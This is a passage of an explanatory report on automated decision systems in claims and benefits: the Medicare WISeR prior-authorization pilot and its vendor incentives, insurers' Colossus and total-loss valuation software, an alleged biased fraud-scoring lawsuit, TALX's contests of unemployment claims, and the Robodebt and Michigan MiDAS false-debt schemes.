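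CMS calls a refusal at this stage a "non-affirmation." A vendor can issue one if the patient does not meet the coverage rules or the paperwork is incomplete. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask each time to discuss it with a clinician who knows the field.

Neither the doctor nor the patient can appeal the vendor's refusal. Noridian, the regional contractor for Arizona and Washington, reminded doctors in its *WISeR Connection* (2026) that only denied claims, meaning bills, can be appealed. To get that far, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, carry out the treatment anyway, send the bill and have Medicare deny it. Medicare then denies the related bills as well. After that, the usual Medicare appeals process applies. A patient who can't risk having to pay for a spinal operation therefore has no way to appeal and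 can only hope that the vendor changes its decision.

A doctor may also skip prior authorization and treat the patient first. The vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, and the doctor has 45 days to supply the records. For this reason, CMS describes prior authorization under WISeR as optional. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was not persuaded. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO's lawyers noted that the same vendor reviews the claim either way, whereas reviewers had previously examined fewer than 1% of Medicare claims by hand.

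CMS told vendors to exempt doctors from the reviews if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved, and let vendors set a lower threshold. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, chose 80%, according to its *WISeR Model*, and notified the first exempt doctors on June 1.

### A quarter of the saving

The vendors earn nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, CMS calculates a fee in four steps. It starts with the average amount that Medicare pays for the treatment in that area, leaving out the patient's share. It lowers this by the percentage of claims for the treatment that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, since the vendor can't take credit for those. It takes 25% of what is left. Finally it multiplies the result by a quality factor, which depends on how accurate and punctual the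 vendor's decisions were:

fee = average payment × (1 − 2025 denial rate) × 25% × quality factor

If Medicare usually pays $8,000 for an operation and denied 5% of the claims for it in 2025, the vendor's fee for refusing one such operation is $1,900. A quality score of 85% or more leaves the fee unchanged, a score from 60% to 84% cuts it by 5%, and a score below 60% cuts it by 10%, to $1,710. A vendor that dropped from the top band to the bottom could make up the lost income with about 11% more refusals.

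CMS has stronger penalties. It says in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that it can withhold a vendor's pay or expel it from the pilot for poor performance, and that it will audit decisions regularly. The vendor also loses its entire fee if the doctor wins on resubmission within 120 days or if Medicare pays after an appeal, and CMS takes back any fee it has already paid. CMS argues that vendors have a reason to get the first decision right, because they bear the cost of every resubmission but can collect only one fee per patient for a treatment.

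That reasoning holds as long as doctors and patients keep contesting refusals. If they give up, the vendor collects the same fee whether the operation was useless or badly needed, because the formula counts both refusals as savings. CMS also treats a resubmission after the 120-day limit as a new request, so under the rule's wording, a vendor could refuse an operation, approve it five months later and keep the fee for the refusal.

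A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps all of the money it saves by refusing a treatment, while a WISeR vendor gets a quarter at most. But if the refusal makes a patient sick enough to need a hospital stay, the insurer has to pay for it and the vendor doesn't. CMS says it will monitor patients' health, but the fee formula does not include it.

### What CMS was writing to its vendors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. These include contracts, complaints from doctors, and status reports that the regional contractors sent to CMS. EFF published another 800 pages in October, as Cohen and Guariglia announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (2026).

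About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not fully tested and would not have all its functions in time. It blamed changing requirements and too little time to test with doctors. Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start. In April the company was still developing and testing some features.

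According to the status reports, vendors missed the 72-hour deadline on many requests in the first months. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

EFF also published a status report dated March 30, 2026, with the decisions of two of the six vendors. Together they refused more than 20,000 requests in the program's first three months. Virtix, one of the two, refused more requests than it approved. Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than 90% of requests in full, but they review a much wider range of care, while CMS picked the WISeR treatments because it suspected that many were unnecessary. A high refusal rate could mean that CMS picked well, that Virtix was refusing patients who met the rules, or that doctors new to the process were leaving out documents, and the totals don't show which.

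CMS had its own doubts and wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March. Lars Hanson described the letters and the replies in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Vendor and state | What CMS wrote | What the vendor replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
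| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: doctors and patients had received no decision letters at all | It had joined about a month after the others; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review; it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17: doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | CMS released no written reply |
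| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal, due on January 5 and then on February 5, still did not work; CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold pay | CMS released no written reply |

The decision letter is supposed to explain a refusal in detail and include the tracking number that a doctor needs for the bill. Without the letter, the doctor doesn't know what to fix when resubmitting and may not know that the vendor has made a decision.

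### Weeks of waiting

In March 2026, CMS collected feedback from doctors' offices about Innovaccer. One office described "patients calling our offices crying in pain" while they waited for approval. Another respondent had seen three patients cry at the bedside because they had heard nothing about their requests for cement injections. CMS had meant to choose treatments that could wait, but a patient with a broken vertebra may find the pain unbearable even if the delay isn't life-threatening.

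A third respondent had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number, which the regional contractor normally creates within 36 hours. That patient was waiting for an administrative step, not for a medical judgment by software or a person. If Innovaccer was approving everything, as it had planned, Ohio's patients were waiting weeks for approvals that were certain to come.

The most detailed figures on waiting times come from Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved, and that they had hired extra staff for the paperwork. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published the results. The sample is small, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses or delays a procedure, but their answers fit CMS's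 own complaints about Virtix. In KFF Health News, Darius Tahir's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reported similar accounts from doctors and patients elsewhere, some of whom called the trial "horrendous."

This evidence doesn't establish how many people the pilot has harmed. Hanson points out that the warning letters cover only the first three months and do not show that anyone lost necessary care. The status reports count decisions, not patients, so they don't distinguish people who went without an operation from those who got one after a second request. The doctors' comments are evidence of pain and delay in particular cases, but offices that had no trouble have little reason to write in. CMS promises audits that could show how many refusals were wrong, but EFF's list of the released records includes only a guide to the audit process, not any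 results.

The AI's role is no clearer. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations, and after two large releases of documents, EFF still says little is known about how the systems work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether software flagged most of the refused requests, or how closely the clinicians looked before they agreed. A clinician's signature alone is a weak guarantee of careful review, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim showed.

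### Teething trouble?

CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began. In their replies, the vendors mostly described the strain of a rushed start, which could explain much of what went wrong. Companies can fix backlogs, unsent letters and a broken portal, and Genzeon and Zyter both said within weeks that they largely had. CMS's letters to the vendors also show it doing its job, setting deadlines and warning that their pay was at risk.

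In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises the same vigilance for the rest of the pilot. It defends WISeR more broadly by saying that the model applies to a narrow set of treatments, leaves coverage rules alone and requires a clinician to sign off on every refusal, and that vendors should eventually approve most requests within hours or days. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, the health policy scholar Miranda Yaver (2026) found it ironic that the government announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to cut back on prior authorization. CMS says both efforts aim to require checks only where they are worthwhile.

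The start-up explanation is less convincing for Washington. On September 2, eight months into the pilot, the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reported that CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline. A rushed launch also doesn't explain the "denial patterns" that CMS had questioned in March. The fee formula is part of CMS's design for the pilot, and it will work the same way once every portal is running smoothly.

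### Congress and the December deadline

A legal dispute over how CMS introduced the pilot gave opponents their best chance of ending it. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect, and Congress can then vote to cancel it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CMS, had not sent Congress the notice that created WISeR. It argued that the notice was only guidance, that joining was voluntary and that Medicare's coverage rules stayed the same.

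On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the notice was a rule and that the department should have submitted it. GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors, because the regional contractors must follow the vendors' decisions even though they still issue the denials. GAO also thought that the new technology and the vendors' pay could change which claims Medicare approves. As the law requires, GAO was judging what might happen, and it acknowledged that the actual effect on patients was still unclear. Its finding strongly supports the view that CMS gave the vendors real power, but it is not evidence that they have misused it.

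Eight days later, Democrats introduced a resolution to cancel the pilot. Opponents could not filibuster it if the Senate voted by July 11, according to *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), from Georgetown University's Medicare Policy Initiative. In June, Democrats also pressed CMS for more data on the pilot, as Emily Olsen reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026). In July, the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up the resolution.

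Some Republicans had doubts too. In June the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the stopgap law that Congress passed instead did not affect the pilot.

CMS has said it may add companies, regions and treatments in later years. In a June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF, officials listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, and acknowledged that some of these requests would need faster answers. The pilot was still running in early December 2026. The stopgap law expires on December 11, so the next spending bill could include the ban. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

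## How does software reduce injury, car, home and unemployment claims?

Car and home insurers usually accept that they owe something but dispute the amount. Most of their denials are therefore partial, and a customer who gets a check may not notice that the insurer denied part of the claim. Software has helped insurers set these amounts since the early 1990s.

### Colossus

Colossus, the best-known program of this kind, puts a price on bodily injuries. It dates from 1988, when an Australian insurer that was losing money asked a software company for help cutting its payouts. Allstate was the first American insurer to test it, and more than 30 others have used it. Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Mark Romano had been Allstate's top in-house expert on Colossus, and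 he wrote as a critic.

Colossus is used mainly to put a dollar value on pain and suffering, for which there are no bills. An adjuster picks the person's injuries from about 600 codes, each with a severity value. She then enters the treatment, including visits to each kind of specialist, medications, tests and hospital stays, and the final prognosis. Colossus converts severity into dollars at a rate the insurer sets for each region, and it shows a settlement range whose low end is usually 20% below the top. It does not assess medical bills, lost wages or who was at fault, according to the claims-industry group CLM.

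Insurers call adjusting the program's dollar values "tuning." At installation, experienced adjusters agree on what some hypothetical claims are worth, and the insurer then runs a sample of settled claims through the program and compares the results. If the savings are smaller than managers want, the insurer can lower the values. For example, if adjusters used to settle a certain whiplash injury for $10,000, a "payment rate" of 1.25 in Colossus divides that figure by 1.25, so the top of the range for the next such injury becomes $8,000.

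Routine re-tuning of the software can push offers down even if nobody intends it. The usual aim is to match the top of the range to what the insurer has been paying. But the range encourages adjusters to settle below its top, so the next re-tuning would lower the top to match. High jury awards would pull the values back up, but some insurers leave verdicts out of the sample used for tuning.

The information adjusters enter affects the offer as much as the software's tuning does. Romano and Hunter describe how adjusters were trained to look for evidence that a herniated disc was pressing on the spine. If they didn't find it, they were to enter a milder soft-tissue injury, which lowers the offer, whatever the patient's doctors concluded. An adjuster might also lower the offer by recording an injury as resolved when the medical records call for more treatment.

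Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which sold Colossus, publicly promoted it as a way to make injury valuations consistent. That is a fair aim, since adjusters on their own can value the same injury quite differently. But Romano and Hunter quote class action documents that include a CSC slide on what Colossus "really" does, and the first answer on it was "Lowers indemnity payouts." A CSC director testified that a number of customers had saved an average of 19% to 19.8%. Savings alone don't prove underpayment, because the insurers may have been overpaying before, but a vendor that offers many insurers roughly the same 20% has not first checked which of them overpay. The class action, against many insurers and vendors, ended in a 2009 settlement that paid class members more than $400 million.

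### The 2010 settlement

State regulators spent 18 months examining Allstate's use of Colossus. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, though Romano and Hunter say 47 signed. The examiners' main finding, according to Automotive Fleet, was that Allstate had not tuned the program consistently across its regions. Two people with the same injury could therefore get different offers even where local costs were the same.

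New York official Steve Nachman called Colossus a "black box to regulators" in PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate's use of Colossus cleared* (2010), but said an examination had found no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims." Allstate said the examination had found that the software made decisions more objective and efficient, according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay 10M to states in claims handling settlement*.

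Allstate had to tell claimants when it used Colossus, change how it tuned the program, audit its use more closely and put its injury-claim practices into a single manual. According to SC Injury Law Journal's *Colossus saves Allstate billions in handling automobile accident claims* (2010), the company also could not require adjusters to base settlements solely on Colossus's figure or reward them for settling near it. The $10 million paid for training regulators in claims software, and none of it went to injured people.

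Romano and Hunter objected that the agreement did not mention how adjusters entered data, so the finding of no systemic underpayment may not cover underpayment through data entry, the method that is hardest to detect. The ban on incentives did not apply to the adjusters' bosses, many of whom could earn bonuses. Claimants learned that Allstate had used Colossus but did not get the printout listing the codes and prognosis, which would have let them spot a mistake. The examiners interviewed more than 40 current and former claims workers, but Romano says they never contacted him.

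### A discount for haggling

When a car isn't worth repairing, the insurer calls it a total loss and owes the owner its "actual cash value," roughly what a similar used car would have cost just before the accident. Insurers buy these valuations from companies such as CCC, Mitchell and Audatex, whose software finds similar cars on sale nearby and adjusts their prices for mileage and features. Audatex also subtracted a "typical negotiation" adjustment from advertised prices, on the theory that most buyers negotiate a lower price. Mitchell calls its version a "projected sold adjustment."

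The Sixth Circuit's *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, describes one valuation in detail. Jessica Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan was totaled in an accident in May 2019. She accepted State Farm's offer, later sued over the valuation's deduction for haggling, and then went through the appraisal her policy provided for.

| Step | Amount |
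|---|---|
| Advertised prices of four similar minivans | $15,800 to $18,803 |
| Haggling deduction from each price | $790 to $940 |
| State Farm's offer, after adjusting for mileage and features and averaging | $14,490 |
| State Farm's appraiser | $14,432 |
| Clippinger's appraiser, at first | $17,757 |
| Third appraiser, whose figure became binding | $18,476 |

The deduction took 5% off every advertised price, which lowered the offer by between $790 and $940. The binding appraisal was almost $4,000 higher than the offer, so the deduction explains less than a quarter of the gap. The rest came from other judgments about what the van was worth. State Farm's appraiser thought the original offer was about right.

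Appraisal worked for Clippinger, but each side pays for its own appraiser and half the fee of the third. If the deduction is the only mistake, these costs could easily use up much of the roughly $800 at stake.

Clippinger argued that the deduction is out of date because buyers now compare prices online, so dealers advertise prices that leave no room to negotiate. Some evidence suggested that Audatex had applied the deduction even to dealers who don't haggle. Insurance Business' *Progressive faces class action challenge over total loss auto claims* describes critics' claim that Mitchell's data left out cars that sold above the list price. Insurers reply that some buyers do negotiate. That is surely true, but the question is whether 5% is right on average, which sales records could settle.

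### Can owners sue together?

Courts have mostly avoided that question. Before Clippinger's case, five federal appeals courts had refused to let car owners bring class actions over these valuations. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit joined them in a 10–7 decision, undoing a class that covered 90,000 cars. The majority reasoned that an owner has a case only if the insurer paid less than her car was worth. Some owners may have received a fair price despite the deduction, and State Farm had the right to show this for each car.

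The dissenters replied that State Farm had already valued every car with its own method, so a court could simply remove the deduction and average the prices again. An Arkansas jury did almost exactly that in June 2025, when it found that State Farm had broken its contract with a class of owners. State Farm valued the car of the lead plaintiff, Rose Chadwick, at $4,121 after deductions of about 9% for haggling, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm Agrees to $15M Settlement for Underpaid Vehicle Claims* (2026). State Farm denies the allegations and stopped using Audatex in October 2021.

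The facts about Clippinger's van give some support to both sides. Its value depended on an individual judgment, as the majority said, but that judgment went against State Farm, and refunding the deduction would still have left her underpaid.

Courts continued to refuse class actions in 2026. In April, a court denied a class against Progressive in Illinois after the named plaintiff testified that she thought the deduction was fine (Insurance Business, *Progressive escapes class action over total-loss vehicle valuation method*). In September, a federal judge in New Jersey refused a class against GEICO in a case about a CCC adjustment for the car's condition, not for haggling. The owner may still pursue her own claim (Simpson, 2026, *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*).

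Other cases have cost insurers millions of dollars. In July 2025, a Washington court ordered State Farm to pay more than $54.6 million in two class actions, finding that the negotiation deduction broke the state's consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Ngethpharat v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*. In April 2026, the owners asked the judge to triple $38.3 million of this. Progressive agreed to pay $15.24 million in Colorado, according to *Progressive agrees to settle Colorado total loss class action lawsuit* (Aljets, 2026), and $43 million in Georgia. The Georgia deal covers about 151,485 people, according to *$43 Million Progressive Settlement Resolves Georgia Total Loss Claim Lawsuit*, or roughly $280 each before legal costs. Few people would hire a lawyer for $280, so a ruling against a class usually ends the dispute for everyone in it.

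Public prosecutors can sue without certifying a class. In April 2024 the district attorney of Alameda County, California, sued Progressive, USAA, Mitchell and CCC, according to a presentation to NAIC, the insurance commissioners' association. The district attorney alleges that the software picks cars that aren't truly comparable and then makes adjustments that owners can't check.

### Extra scrutiny for some homeowners

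Software may also slow a claim down. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, saying it had delayed assessing hail damage to her house and refused to pay for part of it. Her co-plaintiff, Riian Wynn, owns a townhouse attached to a white neighbor's. A storm tore the roof membrane off both homes in March 2022, and both owners filed claims with State Farm the same day. Wynn says hers took about three months longer.

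The plaintiffs' evidence of a pattern comes from a 2021 YouGov survey of 799 homeowners insured by State Farm in six Midwestern states, 151 of them Black and 648 white. According to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Black homeowners were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork, and white homeowners were almost a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month.

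This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The survey had 151 Black respondents, so any percentage for that group has a margin of error of about 8 points. The New York University law center that ran the survey and its analysis also represents the plaintiffs, according to NPR Illinois (2022). Homeowners can report how long a claim took, but they can't tell whether an adjuster or a program caused the delay.

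The plaintiffs blame State Farm's fraud screening, which they allege uses software from Duck Creek Technologies and its partner FRISS to give each claim a fraud score. FRISS's AI allegedly uses demographic data about the claimant's neighborhood, according to *State Farm Discriminates Against Black Homeowners When Processing Insurance Claims*. If so, the address could stand in for race, and a high score would send the claim to a person who asks for more documents. State Farm said it takes the suit seriously and that the filing "does not reflect the values we hold."

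In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the three Fair Housing Act claims and let the third go ahead, according to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois court dismisses some but not all causes of action against insurer* (2023). She held that the homeowners "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial gap, a much lower bar than proving one. By February 2024 neither the court nor the parties were sure which AI tools the case was about, according to Mealey's' *Judge Clarifies Discovery Scope After Confusion About AI Insurance Tools* (2024). In January 2025 the court gave State Farm a protective order and refused to make it hand over the evidence the plaintiffs had asked for. *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (Haska and Younas, 2023), a case summary that has since been updated, records that the two sides were still exchanging evidence in February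 2026. Three years after the suit began, it had not established whether State Farm scores claims in the way the homeowners describe.

### Fighting jobless pay for employers

US employers have a reason to contest unemployment claims because their taxes generally rise when former workers collect benefits. TALX, which Equifax bought in 2007, took over this work for large employers. The Federal Trade Commission (2008) challenged a series of acquisitions by which TALX had reduced competition in this work and in supplying job and pay records. The commission and TALX settled the case.

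TALX helped employers decide which claims for jobless benefits to resist and how to appeal. By 2010 it said it handled more than 30% of the country's requests for those benefits, according to *Contesting Jobless Claims Becomes a Boom Industry* (DeParle, 2010) in *The New York Times*. Gerald Grenier, who was mentally disabled, lost his job at a New Hampshire Wal-Mart for pocketing coins from a vending machine. TALX accused him of misconduct and fought his claim. TALX's website said the utility Exelon had removed $408,500 in charges from its unemployment accounts in its first year as a client.

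Jonathan Baird, a legal aid lawyer in New Hampshire, said that TALX often appealed "regardless of merits" and called it "a war of attrition." His clients were people TALX had fought, so he may have seen its worst cases, and employers are entitled to contest claims they think are false. State officials decided the claims, and the reporting describes no software that judged them. TALX resembles the insurers because it fought millions of claims against workers who each had only one.

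States responded mainly by trying to get better information from employers. Utah began exchanging claim records with TALX electronically, according to Equifax's *TALX and State of Utah Offer Streamlined Unemployment Claims Processing*. The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance Extension Act of 2011 required every state to keep charging an employer for benefits paid in error if the employer or its agent had a pattern of answering the state's questions late or inadequately. The law does not address agents that answer on time and then appeal every award.

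## How did data matching create false debts for people on benefits?

Between 2013 and 2025, agencies in Michigan, Australia and the United Kingdom matched records of benefit claims they had already accepted against wage or travel records, and left claimants to explain any mismatch. As far as anyone has established, the errors that led to false debts came from simple arithmetic and incomplete records, not from machine learning.

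### Robodebt, step by step

The Australian scheme that the public called Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, set it up to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process relied on two records that covered different periods. Claimants reported their earnings to Centrelink each fortnight, because Australia sets benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year.

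The department's system divided the tax office's income total evenly among the fortnights, a step called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department contacted the person by post, email or government website, mentioning the difference and asking them to check, confirm or update their income details. If the person did not show that the original reports were right, the department calculated a debt from the averages and demanded repayment.

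The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips or bank statements to account for fortnights five or more years in the past. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department had the power to obtain such records itself. Under Robodebt, it left that work to the claimant.

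### How an average becomes a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
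|---|---|---|
| Her real earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Her averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefits she received | none | full rate |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | none | (A$500 − A$150) × 50% = A$175 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt is 13 × A$175 = A$2,275. The tax office's total and all her reports to Centrelink were correct. The mistake was to treat her average fortnightly income over the year as her actual income in each fortnight. Higher earnings before she lost the job would have increased the false debt. If she had earned A$26,000, the same calculation would give a debt of A$5,525, even though she would have been just as entitled to help in the months when she claimed it.

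Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year and then stopped to study. She claimed Austudy, a payment for students, only in the second half of the year, but the department spread her wages over all twelve months. In 2019 she brought a test case, which Austaxpolicy credits with making the government admit that the scheme was unlawful.

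Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia pointed out that people on benefits are among the least likely to do so, because many have casual or part-time work, or work for only part of the year. He thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

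According to the court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting their later benefits, taking their tax refunds, drawing on their bank accounts and hiring private debt collectors.

The match also turned up debts that were probably real. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the resulting class action had debts that the department had calculated from payslips and bank statements they supplied, rather than from averages. Justice Murphy thought those people had weak cases. A mismatch was therefore a reasonable ground for asking questions, but the department could not lawfully treat it as proof of a debt.

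### What officials knew

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice in 2014 that using averages to work out benefits might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

By the end of 2016 critics were attacking the scheme's accuracy and questioning its legality. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with how it was running. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaged debts many times, but the scheme continued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging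 process were unlawful. The government ended averaging two months later.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was flawed from the outset. It found that averaging did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act required and often gave wrong results, and that the demands caused claimants and their dependants real suffering. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology." The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that a new legal opinion supporting the scheme that year was wrong and came from a lawyer under pressure.

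The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said agencies should normally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. It recommended restoring the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which Parliament had abolished in 2016, because benefit claimants should be treated the same as other debtors. It also wanted the tribunal to publish its important first-level decisions on benefits, so that a ruling against averaging in one person's case would be noticed in other people's cases.

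The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 after hearing from more than 40 witnesses. It found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading colleagues in the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because a criminal court could not hear some of its key evidence, including admissions made during the investigation.

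### Two settlements

The class action began in November 2019. The government settled in 2020 without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The government had already promised to cancel the A$1.763 billion in debts and refund the A$751 million. Under the settlement it paid another A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people. The judge approved A$8.4 million in legal costs, which left roughly A$260 per person.

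The sum was small because most of the money was already being refunded, which left little to sue for except interest. Justice Murphy also wrote that, given a choice between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff up", and he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

The Royal Commission then published documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 two claimants, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to reopen the settlement, arguing that it was no longer fair given this evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, again without admitting liability.

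Justice Beach approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026 and set aside the 2021 orders. He also let the claimants add a claim for misfeasance in public office, a wrong that officials commit when they knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration." He said the government kept it going for two and a half years after its illegality had become clear, in 2017 at the latest.

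About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After deducting the A$35 million that the judge allowed for the company that financed the lawsuit, the average payment is about A$3,500, but payments will vary widely. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the lawyers proposed a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid money they did not owe. People who had paid nothing could get A$350 to A$1,000 if they had evidence of some other loss.

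Claimants who want more must document the harm, with medical evidence for an illness, and can receive up to A$50,000 for personal injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the false debt contributed to the death. In 2021, the court heard from a mother whose son killed himself after the government demanded money that, she said, he did not owe. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

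### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made the averaging mistake, with harsher consequences because it treated the mismatch as fraud. In October 2013 its new $47 million computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), began deciding fraud cases without staff. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reported that the system also looked back six years, to claims from as early as 2007.

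Michigan employers reported wages quarterly, while workers claimed unemployment benefits weekly. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Spreading his pay evenly over the quarter gives $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of his claim. Fraud also requires intent to deceive, and a quarterly wage total contains no evidence of that.

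Michigan fined people it accused of fraud four times the overpayment, the highest such penalty in the country, Government Technology reported. A $3,000 overpayment could become a $15,000 bill before interest. The agency's notices did not explain why it had concluded there was fraud, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group. Some workers learned of the accusation only when the state took part of their wages or tax refund.

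In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone, and it later reopened the cases. Different figures are in circulation because the results changed during the review.

| Type of fraud finding | Stage of review | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | Interim, January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
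| Computer, then staff | Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then staff | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported the 93% figure, which came from Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the inquiry. It is still the most quoted figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which imply about 44,000 reversals in all. The state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

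These are rates of false fraud accusations, not of false debts. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Its evidence for the overpayments was sometimes weak, though. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers cases that staff had handled, attributes 72% of the reversals to quarterly averaging. The US Department of Labor had since told Michigan to stop the practice. The agency now reversed these cases unless the employer supplied wages for each week, and employers often did not. For many of those people, nobody ever established whether they had worked in the weeks they claimed benefits for.

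The share of reversals was much lower where staff had taken part, but at 44% it was still very high. The difference is not a reliable measure of the effect of human review, because the computer referred some cases to investigators and kept others, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff also used the averaged wages, so they were checking the computer's conclusions with the same bad method.

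The state never fully explained the errors. Government Technology reported suspicions that the agency had garbled data while moving it from a 30-year-old mainframe. Records showed that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement of a federal lawsuit that made the agency's new practice binding. Two other lawsuits concerned due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes someone's property. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued agency officials and companies that had worked on the system. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case against the officials proceed in 2019 but upheld judgment for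 the defendants in 2023. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state itself for violating their due process rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

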